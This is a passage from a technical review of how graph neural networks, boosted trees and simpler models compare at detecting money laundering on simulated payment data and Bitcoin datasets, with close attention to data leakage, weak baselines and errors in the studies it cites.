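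On HI-Small, PNA beats XGBoost by 37 points when XGBoost uses only payment fields, but loses by 6 points when XGBoost also uses graph features. The two comparisons use the same types of model and differ only in the input columns.

The Graph Feature Preprocessor software computes those columns. It keeps recent payments in memory as a network, looks for patterns that each new batch of payments completes, and writes the counts into the table. A payment might have a 4 in the column for scatter-gather patterns with three intermediaries, and XGBoost treats this number like any other. Explanation methods can also use the counts. In one flagged payment that Blanuša and colleagues examined with SHAP, a count of two-step cycles was among the two most important inputs.

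On HI-Small, the simplest added features, which count the accounts that each party pays and is paid by, accounted for 37 of the 43 points that XGBoost gained. XGBoost scored 19.8% with payment fields alone and 56.9%, level with PNA, once these counts were added. Adding counts of cycles and scatter-gather patterns, which take much more computing, raised the score to 58.6%, and adding statistics such as the total an account had received raised it to 63.2%.

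The test still favors hand-made features, because the library counts five of the eight shapes that AMLworld plants, and five people worked on both the library and the simulator. The library's settings also affect what it finds. Blanuša and colleagues looked for scatter-gather patterns within a six-hour window, so they would have missed the earlier scheme, in which the intermediaries wait a day before paying D. The fan-in count would still have caught D's three payers if they paid on the same day.

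Blanuša and colleagues also tested their method on real payments, in a network of Ethereum transactions with 1,165 accounts labelled as phishing. Their method no longer beat PNA there. LightGBM with graph features scored 51.0%, XGBoost 49.4% and PNA 51.5%. Phishing is not laundering, but the patterns in that network were not simulated, so the result supports the suspicion that results on AMLworld overstate the feature library's advantage.

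### Multi-GNN, FraudGT and BlazingAML

The graph networks in the 2023 benchmark were standard designs that passed messages only in the direction of the money. Egressy and colleagues then added reverse messages, port numbers and ego IDs, together called Multi-GNN. Shahbazi and colleagues, summarising earlier results on the same data, report that GIN's score on HI-Small rose from 28.7% to 57.2% with reverse messages and port numbers. The small lead mentioned earlier, of graph networks over boosted trees with graph features, came from the best version of Multi-GNN.

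Later designs have widened the gap. Shahbazi and colleagues also cite MEGA-GNN, which handles repeated payments between the same two accounts in a separate step. It reached 78.3% on HI-Medium, compared with 66.5% for a Multi-GNN version of PNA and 65.7% for XGBoost with graph features. These three figures come from different papers, so part of the difference may reflect tuning. Even so, the lead of more than 12 points over XGBoost with graph features is the best evidence in this group of studies that the neural network itself improves results.

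There is less evidence on transformers. In *Blazing AML*, Ye, Laxman and colleagues (2026) compared FraudGT, a graph transformer that detects laundering, with their own system, BlazingAML, which is another way of computing graph features for XGBoost. An analyst describes a laundering pattern as a series of steps, such as "scatter" and "gather", with flexible timing and numbers of accounts, and a compiler turns the description into fast code. Ye and colleagues report that FraudGT has the higher F1 but requires a lot of computation, including for training, and that BlazingAML processes 4.9 times as many payments as FraudGT in the same time. Compared with the Graph Feature Preprocessor, BlazingAML was on average 210 times as fast on ordinary processors and 333 times as fast on graphics processors.

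This does not settle whether a transformer beats well-prepared trees, because the trees in this study were weak. Ye and colleagues added their features step by step on HI-Small, which raised XGBoost's F1 from 11.1% to 46.6%. On the same dataset, Blanuša and colleagues had reached 58.6% with fans, cycles and scatter-gather patterns, and 63.2% after adding account statistics. Ye and colleagues describe their pattern counts as identical to those of the earlier library, so the 12-point difference between 46.6% and 58.6% must come from something else, such as tuning, the other columns or the way they divided the data.

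In BlazingAML's experiments, the benefit of graph features also varied by dataset. On HI-Large, the full set of graph features raised F1 from 20.2% to 58.1%. On LI-Small, adding fan patterns alone lowered F1 from 10.1% to 8.1%, and the full set raised it to only 18.4%. Low-crime datasets such as LI-Small are closer to how rare laundering is in real bank data, but they are still far easier to work with because every training label is correct.

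### The 2026 comparison by Shahbazi and colleagues

In 2026 Shahbazi and colleagues reported a much larger lead for a graph network on HI-Small. The dataset has 5,078,345 payments, of which 5,177 (0.10%) are illicit. They excluded payments from an account to itself and split the remaining payments, about 4.5 million, by time. The test set held 1,237,769 later payments, 2,094 of them illicit.

They built three networks with attention layers. The smallest has two layers and passes messages only forwards. The second has the same design but more capacity. The third, which is the best, is the same size as the second but adds reverse messages, edge updates and port features. Comparing the last two should separate the effect of these additions from that of size. The table gives test results in percent.

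| Model | AUPRC | F1 | Precision | Recall | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network with additions | 64.85 | 68.42 | 63.77 | 69.94 | 1 |
| Ordinary graph network, same size | 34.20 | 40.15 | 38.60 | 41.80 | 1 |
| Ordinary graph network, small | 25.67 | 31.34 | 31.50 | 31.18 | 1 |
| XGBoost | 38.46 | 40.30 | 46.33 | 35.90 | 5 |
| Random forest | 17.97 | 23.89 | 20.64 | 28.47 | 5 |

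The ordinary graph network had a slightly lower AUPRC than XGBoost, even though it could use the payment network. XGBoost had more than twice the AUPRC of the random forest, which is also a tree ensemble. All five models had an AUROC between 97% and 98%, so that measure hardly distinguishes them.

Shahbazi and colleagues trained each tree model five times but each graph network only once. XGBoost's AUPRC had a standard deviation of about one point across its runs, but the equivalent figure for the winning network is unknown. In the 2023 benchmark, the F1 of a GIN with edge updates had a standard deviation of nearly eight points on HI-Small. The winning network's 26-point lead is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but its exact size is uncertain.

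The paper also has errors that affect how to read the scores. Shahbazi and colleagues write that the best network trailed XGBoost by 17.4 points in precision and so traded precision for recall, but in their table the network leads by 17.4 points. The network's F1 is reported as 68.4%, but its precision and recall give 66.7%. They also report the ordinary large network's AUPRC on the validation data as 46% to 47% in the text but 29.4% in the table. None of these errors reverses the ranking, but the last one concerns the model meant to isolate the effect of the additions.

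A larger problem is that the study does not show how much of the 31-point gain came from reverse messages. The best network differs from the ordinary one in four ways, including the loss function used in training. It used focal loss, which concentrates learning on hard cases, while the other networks used a standard weighted loss.

Shahbazi and colleagues say the tree models received the same inputs as the graph neural networks, and attribute the graph neural networks' lead over XGBoost to the structure of the payment network. XGBoost did receive the same data on each account and payment, including how many payments an account made and received and their average size. But it had no counts of cycles or scatter-gather patterns, and it lacked the port features, which are ordinary numbers that would fit into a table. The tree models also had fixed settings, with 300 trees each, and trained on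 a sample of 50 legitimate payments for every illicit one.

Another difficulty is that the account totals appear to cover the whole period, including the test days, so an account's data for 3 September may already reflect payments from 12 September. This would be leakage despite the careful split, and all of the scores could be too high. The comparison between models may still be roughly fair, since every model received these totals. The same study also tested explanations and measures of uncertainty for its networks.

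### How the gap moves with the trees' inputs

*Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026) compares XGBoost without graph features to GIN and PNA on HI-Small, though its aim was to study fairness, not to find the best detector. With payment fields and account numbers, XGBoost scored an F1 of 0.15, against 0.20 for GIN and 0.56 for PNA. Adding each account's country and a single measure of its activity raised XGBoost only to 0.19, but GIN to 0.42. The activity measure is the sum of the logarithms of an account's payment count and total volume, and it evidently helps trees much less than the number of different counterparties does.

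The table puts the HI-Small results in order of how much the trees knew about the network (F1 in percent, rounded).

| Study | What XGBoost received | XGBoost | Best graph network | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multerer and colleagues | Payment fields, account numbers | 15 | 56 | +41 |
| Multerer and colleagues | The same plus country and activity | 19 | 58 | +39 |
| Blanuša and colleagues | Payment fields | 20 | 57 | +37 |
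| Shahbazi and colleagues | Payment fields and account totals | 40 | 68 | +28 |
| Blanuša and colleagues | Payment fields and numbers of counterparties | 57 | 57 | 0 |
| Blanuša and colleagues | All graph features | 63 | 57 | −6 |

The graph networks' lead over the trees shrinks steadily as the trees get more information about the transaction network. The graph network in the last two rows is a standard PNA, and Multi-GNN would do better. The results suggest that graph networks have a modest lead over trees with good graph features and a very large one over trees without them. A bank cannot tell from a paper's headline alone which kind of tree the graph network was compared with.

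The XGBoost column also shows how unreliable a baseline can be. Without pattern counts, the same algorithm scored from 11% (Ye and colleagues) to 40% on the same public dataset. Some of the difference comes from the inputs and some from how the threshold was chosen. Multerer and colleagues chose the threshold on validation data, while Shahbazi and colleagues reported the best F1 at any threshold.

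### TransXion and other simulators

Results from a single simulator may also depend on how criminals are hidden in that simulator. In *TransXion*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same models on four simulated datasets, including their own, also called TransXion. It contains about three million payments among 50,000 people and merchants, whose detailed profiles include information such as the type of business and its usual scale. Normal payments follow from these profiles.

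TransXion uses a software agent to edit existing laundering networks instead of planting fixed patterns. The agent adds intermediaries, splits or merges accounts, and changes amounts and times. A detection model scores each version, and the agent learns which edits lower the score. The simulator then inserts the edited network among accounts whose profiles fit it, or rejects it if it does not fit.

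All models in the main comparison used payment fields as their only features. The graph networks could also use the transaction network, but the trees had no graph features. The table gives the best F1 in each group, in percent.

| Dataset | Best boosted trees | Best Multi-GNN | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLSim (an earlier IBM simulator) | 91.7 | 80.3 | −11 |
| AMLworld | 40.5 | 70.9 | +30 |
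| SAML-D | 26.5 | 97.7 | +71 |
| TransXion | 23.8 | 48.7 | +25 |

The gap between the same two kinds of model ranges from −11 to +71 points. On AMLSim, the payment fields alone are almost enough to identify the criminals. On SAML-D, the graph networks are nearly perfect, and Chen and colleagues provide a likely reason in a separate check of how realistic the payment networks are. Each day's SAML-D payments form tiny separate groups, the largest of which holds about 0.1% of the accounts. A planted pattern probably stands out when ordinary accounts are hardly connected. Real payment networks have one large connected core, which in TransXion covers 89% of the accounts on an average day.

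The tree scores here also need caution. LightGBM's AUROC was 0.49 on AMLSim and 0.41 on TransXion, which is worse than guessing, while XGBoost scored 0.99 and 0.79 using the same columns. This suggests that LightGBM was poorly set up. The customer profiles in TransXion raised XGBoost's AUPRC by about 0.03, so customer information alone did not close the gap either.

Chen and colleagues also directly tested which models planted patterns favour. They kept AMLworld's payment network and let their agent edit only the laundering. The F1 of a Multi-GNN version of GIN dropped from 63.7% to 50.4%, while XGBoost's dropped from 40.5% to 38.5%, so the graph network's lead fell from 23 points to 12. The graph network had evidently relied in part on the shapes of the original laundering patterns. The GIN's F1 dropped further, to 48.1%, in another run where the agent trained against boosted trees. So even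 if the agent trained against a graph network in the first run, that probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

### Few tests of transparent models

None of these comparisons includes a logistic regression, an additive model or a rule list, so they measure the gap between tree ensembles and graph networks but not the gap between transparent models and tree ensembles. This omission matters because many banks still use rules. The missing test would be easy to run, because the AMLworld data are public and the most valuable graph features are a few counts of counterparties. An additive model could fit a separate curve to each count. It is unknown whether such a model would come near the 57% that XGBoost reached with these features, since XGBoost can also combine the counts with amounts, times and currencies.

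GARG-AML, by Deprez, Baesens, Verdonck and Verbeke, is the closest thing to a transparent competitor. It uses a formula based on an account's surroundings in the network to score the account for smurfing, the practice of moving money through many intermediaries in small sums, and it needs no labels. Shahbazi and colleagues report that on AMLworld data its AUPRC was competitive with, or better than, that of supervised trees and graph networks at low cut-offs. This is encouraging for interpretable methods, but smurfing is one of the patterns planted in AMLworld, so the score has the same advantage as the feature library. A bank would also need methods for other forms of laundering.

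Deprez and colleagues reviewed 97 papers on network analysis against money laundering, all published before 2023. About half relied on hand-designed network features, and researchers used logistic regression and tree models to classify cases throughout the period. The use of graph neural networks rose sharply only in 2022. Unsupervised methods were the most common, which fits the shortage of labels.

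They then compared hand-made features, random-walk methods (which sample paths through the network to describe an account's surroundings) and deep networks under the same conditions, on AMLworld data and a Bitcoin dataset. Network information improved detection, but they advise caution with graph neural networks because the results depend on how rare the illicit cases are and on the shape of the network. They also warn that public datasets can give overly optimistic results. Because the team has no product or dataset to promote, the study is a useful counterweight to papers that introduce a new model.

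### Seeing one bank or all of them

The headline scores on AMLworld come from models given every payment at every simulated bank, which is more data than any real bank has. In the earlier example, a bank that holds only D's account would see three payments arriving but not O's payments to the intermediaries.

Altman and colleagues tested how much pooling across banks improves detection, using LightGBM with graph features on the 30 busiest banks. In the first set-up, each bank computed features from its own payments and trained its own model. In the second, the banks still computed features privately but trained one model together. In the third, they also pooled their payments into a single network. Training a shared model generally raised F1, and pooling the payments raised it considerably more. The experiment did not include a graph neural network, so it does not show how much of such a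 model's lead would remain if it saw only one bank's payments. The lead might well shrink, because the distant connections that message passing uses are often at other banks.

Real banks can pool data only if they protect their customers' privacy. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) studied this problem in Project Aurora, which tested privacy-enhancing technologies on synthetic data. Östman and colleagues describe the data as two months of payments across six countries and 29 financial institutions. The BIS has not disclosed how it generated them, though the method follows principles similar to those of AMLSim and AMLworld. Without knowing how the simulator disguises laundering among ordinary payments, outsiders cannot judge how far Aurora's results depend on it. Project Hertha, which the BIS ran with the Bank of England, also used synthetic data, to study what the operator of a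 retail payment system could detect. Both projects concern who sees the data, which may matter more to a bank than the choice between XGBoost and a graph network.

### What simulated payments can and cannot show

Simulated data are good for controlled comparisons. The labels are complete, so researchers can measure recall properly, which a bank can't do because it never learns what it missed. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, as Chen and colleagues did with the laundering and Altman and colleagues did with data sharing. The finding that graph features close most of the gap comes from a controlled comparison, and it holds across several of AMLworld's datasets.

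The size of a gap is much less transferable. Precision depends on how often innocent customers make payments in the same patterns as criminals, and a simulator's designers set that rate, directly or indirectly. IBM's realism checks mostly cover totals, such as the number of payments per account and the mix of payment types, which roughly match Federal Reserve data. Scatter-gather and gather-scatter patterns make up about one payment in 21,440 in LI-Large, close to the one in 21,000 that another team found at a large Italian bank. This match is weak support because the bank's figure covers only the patterns the team managed to find. Neither check covers how many supermarkets, payroll offices or landlords have payment patterns that resemble laundering.

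Simulated data is also easier to learn from than real data. Every illicit payment in AMLworld's training data is labelled without delay, whereas a bank's model learns from what its old system flagged. Models might compare differently with incomplete labels, because a flexible model can learn the old system's blind spots more closely than a simple one can.

A model trained on one simulated dataset can fail on another that differs only slightly. Altman and colleagues trained models on high-crime data and applied them unchanged to low-crime data from the same simulator, with the same economy and the same eight laundering patterns. The datasets differed mainly in how often criminals laundered money. PNA scored 36.6% on LI-Medium, better than the 27.7% it reached when trained there directly, but on LI-Small both PNA and XGBoost with graph features scored 0.0%. Five more rounds of training on LI-Small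 raised PNA's score to 27.4%.

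## Experiments on Bitcoin transactions and their re-evaluation

Anyone can download Bitcoin's ledger of every transaction, so researchers can study real payments rather than simulated ones. The ledger covers the whole network, which no bank's records do, but it contains addresses instead of names. An address works like an account number, except that a user can create as many as they like at no cost.

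In 2019 Elliptic, a company that traces illicit cryptocurrency, published labels for a small part of the Bitcoin ledger. This dataset, also called Elliptic, became the standard test of detection models on real payments. Google Scholar listed 1,154 works citing it by 13 October 2026 (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, 2026). Random forests have scored higher than graph neural networks on these data since the first experiments, but audits in 2026 found that the data contain information from the future. In the only test that removed the known leaks, which used a related dataset, a random forest did no better than a logistic regression.

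### The Elliptic data

Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019), a team from IBM, MIT and Elliptic, introduced the data in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*. It contains 203,769 transactions and 234,355 links between them. Each node is a transaction, not an account, and a link means one transaction spends bitcoin that another paid out. In the earlier laundering scheme, O's payment to A and A's payment to D would be two nodes joined by a link.

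The transactions come in 49 time steps, about two weeks apart. Each step covers less than three hours, and no links connect transactions in different steps. Liang and colleagues matched the steps to the ledger and found that they run from 1 January 2016 to 2 October 2017.

Elliptic labelled 46,564 of the transactions, 4,545 as illicit and 42,019 as licit, and left the other 77% unlabelled. Transactions sent by scams, ransomware, Ponzi schemes and terrorist organisations count as illicit, and those sent by exchanges, miners and wallet providers count as licit. The label therefore describes the sender's business and does not show whether a particular payment launders money. Elliptic's staff also used rules of thumb to label entities, based on, for example, the number of inputs a transaction has and whether it reuses addresses. The number of inputs is also a column in the data, so a model may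 partly relearn those rules.

Each transaction has 165 features besides its time step. Weber and colleagues describe 93 of them as local information, such as the fee and the number of inputs, and the other 72 as summaries of the neighbouring transactions. (The count of 71 given earlier is Maganti's.) Elliptic hid the meaning of the columns to protect its intellectual property and rescaled all the values. An analyst could therefore read the weights of a logistic regression on these data without knowing what the weighted features measured.

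Most researchers use a temporal split, training on steps 1 to 34 and testing on steps 35 to 49. The training period ends on 18 March 2017, and the test period starts on 31 March.

### Random forests led from the start

The table gives F1 scores for illicit transactions in the test period from the 2019 paper and from a 2026 re-evaluation by Maganti. A dash means the study did not test the model.

| Model | Weber and colleagues (2019) | Maganti (2026) |
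|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.481 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary neural network, no links | 0.653 | 0.549 |
| GCN | 0.628 | 0.503 |
| Skip-GCN | 0.705 | – |
| EvolveGCN | 0.720 | – |
| GAT | – | 0.610 |
| GraphSAGE | – | 0.689 |
| XGBoost | – | 0.775 |
| Random forest | 0.788 | 0.821 |

The five models from GCN to GraphSAGE are graph neural networks. GCN averages the data of a transaction and its neighbours with fixed weights. Skip-GCN also sends the transaction's own data straight to the output. EvolveGCN adjusts the network's weights from one time step to the next. GAT uses attention, and GraphSAGE keeps a transaction's own state separate from the average of its neighbours.

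In the 2019 experiments, the random forest's F1 score was 0.31 higher than the transparent model's and 0.07 higher than the best graph network's. Few of the transactions the forest flagged were innocent (precision 0.956), but it missed about a third of the illicit ones (recall 0.670).

Network data still helped the forest, whose F1 was 0.694 without the 72 neighbour columns and 0.788 with them. When Weber and colleagues added the GCN's embedding of each transaction to the full set of columns, F1 rose only to 0.796. Most of the gain from network data therefore came from the neighbour columns, which are computed with fixed formulas. Similarly, simple counts of counterparties brought most of the gain on simulated payments.

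Later papers have often reported this result backwards. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Normalisation and Initialisation Strategies for Graph Neural Networks in Blockchain Anomaly Detection*, write that the 2019 paper showed improvements over traditional methods, although they later quote its scores correctly, with the random forest well ahead. Maganti sets out to overturn a consensus that graph networks win on this dataset, but misquotes the evidence for it, giving the 2019 random forest an F1 of 0.64 instead of 0.788. Unlike the 2019 paper that started this work, some studies did report a win for graph networks. *Detecting Anomalous Cryptocurrency Transactions* (2022), for example, found that a GCN outperformed classic methods on Bitcoin data.

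### Keeping the test period out of training

Maganti's main concern is which data a graph network can use during training. In transductive training, the network trains on the whole graph, including the test period's transactions and links, with only the test labels hidden. In inductive training, the graph stops at the end of the training period. A bank that trains a model in June for use from July has no July payments to train on, so only inductive training matches its situation.

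Transductive training can leak information from later transactions even though their labels stay hidden. If a June payment is linked to a July payment, message passing mixes the July payment's data into the June payment's state. Many networks also contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale values by the mean and spread of all the transactions in the graph, so any July transactions in the graph affect the scaling of June's.

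Maganti trained each graph network only on steps 1 to 34 and repeated the training with ten random starting points. The random forest reached 0.821 (standard deviation 0.003), and GraphSAGE, the best graph network, reached 0.689 (standard deviation 0.017). The difference between the two models is far larger than the variation between runs.

To measure the effect of transductive training, Maganti then trained GraphSAGE both ways with the same settings and the same ten random seeds. The transductive version scored 0.294 and the inductive version 0.689, although the transductive version could use test-period data and would be expected to score higher. Maganti explains that messages from the test period carried noise into the training transactions. This cannot be right, because, as the same paper notes, no link joins two time steps. Batch normalisation is a more plausible route for test-period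 data to affect training, but nobody has tested whether it can account for a drop of 0.395. An unnoticed difference between the two set-ups is also possible.

The paper's description of the 2019 GCN as transductive is also doubtful, because Weber and colleagues state that they trained it inductively.

Maganti trained a hybrid model, a random forest that used the 165 original columns and the 256 numbers that GraphSAGE computes for each transaction. An early draft reported an F1 of 0.807 for this hybrid when the graph included test-period data. With inductive training, which excludes that data, the F1 fell to 0.699, while a random forest on the original columns alone scored 0.823 in the same experiment. Exposure to the test period had thus raised the hybrid's score, although it lowered GraphSAGE's own.

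Maganti points out that extra columns can hurt a forest because each tree chooses from a random subset of columns at every test, so 256 noisy columns crowd out the useful ones. Overfitting probably plays a part as well. The networks reached an F1 of 0.97 to 0.99 on the training transactions, so the numbers they produce look like near-perfect predictors there. The trees come to rely on these numbers, which are much less accurate for later transactions.

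The hybrid experiment also shows that the links carry some information. When Maganti replaced GraphSAGE with the same network but without links, the hybrid's F1 dropped from 0.699 to 0.680. When the forest received only the network's numbers as input, its F1 was 0.684 with links and 0.649 without.

### Two limits of the 2026 comparison

Maganti stopped training each neural network when its F1 on the test period no longer improved, which is a separate leak of test data into training. Suppose a network scores 0.64, 0.69 and 0.66 on the test period after 80, 100 and 120 rounds. Early stopping keeps the version that scored 0.69, but a bank could not have known in advance to stop after 100 rounds. The graph networks' scores are therefore probably somewhat too high. The random forest did not benefit from this leak, so its real lead is probably larger than reported.

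Maganti also finds that random links work better than real ones, but the evidence for this is much weaker than it appears. GraphSAGE scored 0.290 with the real links, 0.316 with no links and 0.380 with randomly shuffled links, and Maganti concludes that the real network is harmful. But the same architecture scored 0.689 in the main experiment, so the shuffling test used a version that was working badly. That version's score, precision and AUROC are almost identical to those of the failed transductive version, which suggests that the two shared a set-up. The test shows only that, compared with having no links, random links helped a badly trained network and real links made it slightly worse. For the well-trained network, the comparison with the ordinary neural network (0.689 against 0.549) suggests that real links help.

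Better tuning might also have raised the graph networks' scores. Maganti's GCN scored 0.503, well below the 0.628 reported in 2019. Dang and colleagues raised the AUPRC of a GAT from 0.602 to 0.657 by changing only its starting weights and a normalisation step, and their best model, a GraphSAGE, reached 0.668. They tested on steps 40 to 49 and ran no random forest on that split, so their results do not show whether a well-tuned graph network would match one.

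Maganti also compares the models when a missed crime costs more than a false alarm. In that comparison, GraphSAGE and GAT have a lower cost than the random forest once a miss costs five times as much. This conflicts with the main results, in which the forest has higher precision than GAT (0.96 against 0.59) and higher recall (about 0.72 against 0.64). The forest therefore makes fewer errors of both kinds than GAT and should have a lower cost at any ratio.

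### The dark-market shutdown

A dark market closed between steps 42 and 43, in early to mid-July 2017 by the dates above. Illicit transactions became rare, and every model failed. Weber and colleagues observed this in 2019 and tried retraining the random forest after each test step, generously assuming that the true labels were available immediately. It still did not reliably find the new illicit transactions.

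*Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (Khaleghpour, 2026) reports a random forest's average precision, a way of computing AUPRC, for two parts of the test period. It was 0.925 in steps 35 to 41 and 0.537 from step 42 on. An F1 for the whole test period does not show this drop. The early part contains 675 of the 1,083 illicit test transactions, so a model can score well overall and be nearly useless in the last months.

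Maganti attributes the failure to a drop in the base rate. About 11.6% of labelled transactions were illicit during training, but less than 1% were in the worst steps after the shutdown, so a threshold that suited the old rate did not suit the new one. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) instead attributes the failure to concept shift, meaning that the new illicit transactions look different from the old ones.

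If only the base rate has changed, a bank can move the threshold, but if the criminals' behaviour has changed, it needs new examples, which may take months to arrive.

Most of the evidence suggests that behaviour changed. A lower base rate alone would reduce precision but not recall or AUROC, and both of these fell. Average recall fell from 0.542 to 0.087 in Maganti's step-by-step results for one GraphSAGE version, and AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.853 in Khaleghpour's experiment. The GraphSAGE version also scored only 0.027 in step 49, even though the illicit share was back at 11.8%. Maganti supports the base-rate explanation by showing that the features as a whole hardly changed at the shutdown, but nearly all transactions in those steps are licit, so even a complete change among the few illicit ones would barely affect the overall features.

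The choice of alert threshold still matters. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (Bhatt and Sharma, 2026) trained a logistic regression on the ten steps before each test step and chose the alert threshold from the same data. Missed illicit transactions were weighted 10 or 25 times as heavily as false alarms. The total loss was often close to double, or more than double, the loss under the best threshold chosen with hindsight. No bank could match that benchmark, and in a step with few illicit transactions the best threshold depends partly on luck. Even so, the experiment shows that a transparent model is no safer than a complex one if nobody revises its threshold.

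### What the hidden columns contain

Elliptic's secrecy about its columns also hid a deeper problem. In *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026) worked out what most of the columns mean. They started from a public list that links 99.5% of the transactions to the Bitcoin ledger and identified the rest themselves. Elliptic had rescaled each column to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which preserves the relative distances between values. In a column that counts something, the smallest gap between two different values therefore corresponds to one unit. Šafář and colleagues used such clues to guess each column's meaning, then recomputed the column from the ledger. Their results matched Elliptic's values exactly for 91 of the 94 local columns and 60 of the 72 neighbour columns.

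Only 21 of the local columns describe the transaction itself. The rest describe the addresses involved, for example how much bitcoin they had received, how many payments they had made and how long they had been active. Elliptic calculated these totals once, at block 575,059 of the ledger. The last test transaction is in block 487,975, and Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so the totals were calculated more than a year and a half after the test period ended.

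This produces three leaks, which work in different ways.

The simplest leak comes from normalisation. Elliptic computed the mean and spread of each column from all 49 steps, so the rescaled training data contain some information about the test period. For example, if fees rose sharply in the test period, every training fee would appear lower than it would have at the time. The effect is probably small. When Maganti rescaled the columns using only the training steps, the random forest's F1 changed by 0.003. However, a tree depends only on the order of the values, which rescaling does not change, so this test does not show how much the other models gained from the leak.

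The address totals leak future information. Suppose an address belonging to a dark market makes its second payment in step 10. An investigator at that moment would see two payments, but the dataset shows all the payments the address made until 2019, perhaps 900. The model can learn that addresses with about 900 payments tend to be illicit, and it receives the same kind of total for the test transactions. For a payment in step 40, the totals include everything the address did afterwards, such as becoming inactive when its market closed, which no investigator could have known at the time.

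A model can identify illicit addresses from its training data when they reappear in the test data. If an address pays in step 20 and again in step 37, its totals are identical in both rows, because Elliptic calculated them only once. Its label is normally identical too, because the label comes from the sender. A flexible model can therefore learn a narrow rule such as "exactly 412 incoming payments and a lifetime of 203 days means illicit", which works in step 37 only because the same address was in the training data. The temporal split does not prevent this, because the address appears on both sides of it.

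These findings also change how to read the audits. Maganti found that the local columns accounted for 82.4% of the random forest's feature importance, and that column 52 ranked first or second for the forest, XGBoost and a graph network. According to Šafář and colleagues, column 52 is an address total, so one of the two most useful inputs to each model contained information from the future. Bhatt and Sharma wrongly state that their data contain no forward-looking information. Khaleghpour computed new graph features, such as the number of links and measures of centrality, from past links only, but kept Elliptic's original columns beside them. The new features alone had an average precision of 0.049, about what random guessing gives when 4.6% of cases are illicit, and adding them to the original columns did not improve the results.

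Šafář and colleagues also describe a flaw in the data that puts graph networks at a disadvantage. Because each time step covers less than three hours, the released network leaves out many of the transactions that funded the ones it contains, and some transactions appear to have no source of money. The neighbour columns do not have this gap, because Elliptic computed them from the full ledger. The graph networks received these columns too, but their message passing used the incomplete network. This may partly explain the weak results of graph networks and of Khaleghpour's features.

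Nobody knows how much the leaks inflate the scores on the original dataset, because Šafář and colleagues did not rerun any models. Elliptic's licence forbids them to publish a corrected version, so they released a tool for building clean data instead.

### Elliptic++ with the leaks removed

Liang and colleagues did measure the effect, but on Elliptic++, a dataset that extends Elliptic to addresses. *Demystifying Fraudulent Transactions and Illicit Nodes in the Bitcoin Network* (Elmougy and Liu, 2023) introduced the dataset. It has 265,354 labelled addresses, 14,266 of them illicit, and describes each with 55 columns, such as amounts sent, fees, and the first and last blocks in which the address was active. Each address appears only once, so the same address cannot be in both training and test data.

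The dataset had two other leaks. Elmougy and Liu split the addresses 70:30 by their position in the file, not by date, and each address's columns summarised its whole history. Liang and colleagues first reproduced the published result with columns they had rebuilt from the ledger. They then assigned each address to the training or test period by its first appearance and cut off each training address's history at the end of the training period. The random forest's scores are averages of ten runs.

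| Test | Forest precision | Forest recall | Forest F1 | Regression precision | Regression recall | Regression F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original split and columns | 0.916 | 0.787 | 0.846 | 0.499 | 0.062 | 0.110 |
| Temporal split, original columns | 0.381 | 0.196 | 0.257 | 0.199 | 0.520 | 0.288 |
| Temporal split, corrected columns | 0.407 | 0.228 | 0.291 | 0.198 | 0.506 | 0.285 |

Nearly all of the drop in the forest's score comes from the change to a temporal split. The old split inflated the score because it ignored dates. For example, if a ransomware gang creates 100 addresses in one week and uses each of them once for a similar amount, the old split puts about 70 of them in the training data and 30 in the test data. The trees can learn that addresses active in those few blocks with those amounts are illicit, and then easily find the other 30. Under the temporal split, every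 test address is newer than every training address, so such a rule never applies. Logistic regression gained nothing from the old split because it gives each column a single weight and cannot isolate one week.

The new split may also have exposed the models to the shutdown, which falls within the new test period. The forest's drop from 0.846 to 0.257 therefore probably reflects both the removal of a leak and a real change in criminal behaviour. The base rate does not explain the drop, because about 5.4% of addresses were illicit in the training period and 5.3% in the test period.

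Correcting the columns had little effect because it altered only 1.45% of the training addresses. Most addresses were active too briefly for the columns to leak much information about their future. The forest's small gain, from 0.257 to 0.291, is about as large as the variation between its runs.

The two models have equal F1 scores but flag very different numbers of addresses. With the corrected columns, the logistic regression would flag about 12,500 of the 92,449 test addresses, about 2,500 of them illicit, while the forest would flag about 2,700, about 1,100 of them illicit. A small team would prefer the forest's shorter list, and an organisation that fears missing criminals would prefer the regression's. The difference depends partly on the threshold, which Liang and colleagues left at 0.5 for both models. They also kept the default settings, without tuning or extra weight on the rare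 illicit cases, so that their results would be comparable with the original ones. A tuned forest might regain a lead. They did not test any graph networks.

### Which rankings survive

The lead of tree ensembles over transparent models is the most doubtful ranking. It is about 0.3 in both studies of the original Elliptic data, but those data contain the address totals, and a forest can exploit repeated exact values far better than a logistic regression. The temporal split on Elliptic++ is the only comparison without the known leaks, and there the lead in F1 disappeared. The two datasets differ in what they label, so this result does not prove that the lead on the original data was false.

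The lead of random forests over graph networks has better support, since two teams found it seven years apart with different graph networks. Both teams used a temporal split, so the choice of split cannot explain the lead. The address totals might explain it if forests benefit from them more than graph networks do, which is plausible because averaging over neighbours blurs the exact values that identify an address. Until someone runs both kinds of model on clean columns and complete neighbourhoods, the result has been shown only for the published dataset.

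Graph networks beat logistic regression in most of these tests, though Maganti's GCN did not. That comparison has the same problem with leaking columns, and nobody has repeated it without them.

### What a bank can take from Bitcoin data

A bank knows its customers' names, incomes and businesses but sees only the payments that touch its own accounts. A Bitcoin analyst has no names but sees every payment, and so can follow the money directly. Weber and colleagues point out that banks are in effect expected to know their customers' customers too, and that in practice they often find out by telephoning each other.

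The scores therefore do not carry over from Bitcoin to banks or from banks to Bitcoin. A bank could not build the 72 neighbour columns that raised the 2019 forest's score from 0.694 to 0.788, because they require the neighbours' own transactions, many of which would be at other banks. But a bank has columns that no Bitcoin model has, such as whether payments fit the customer's stated business.

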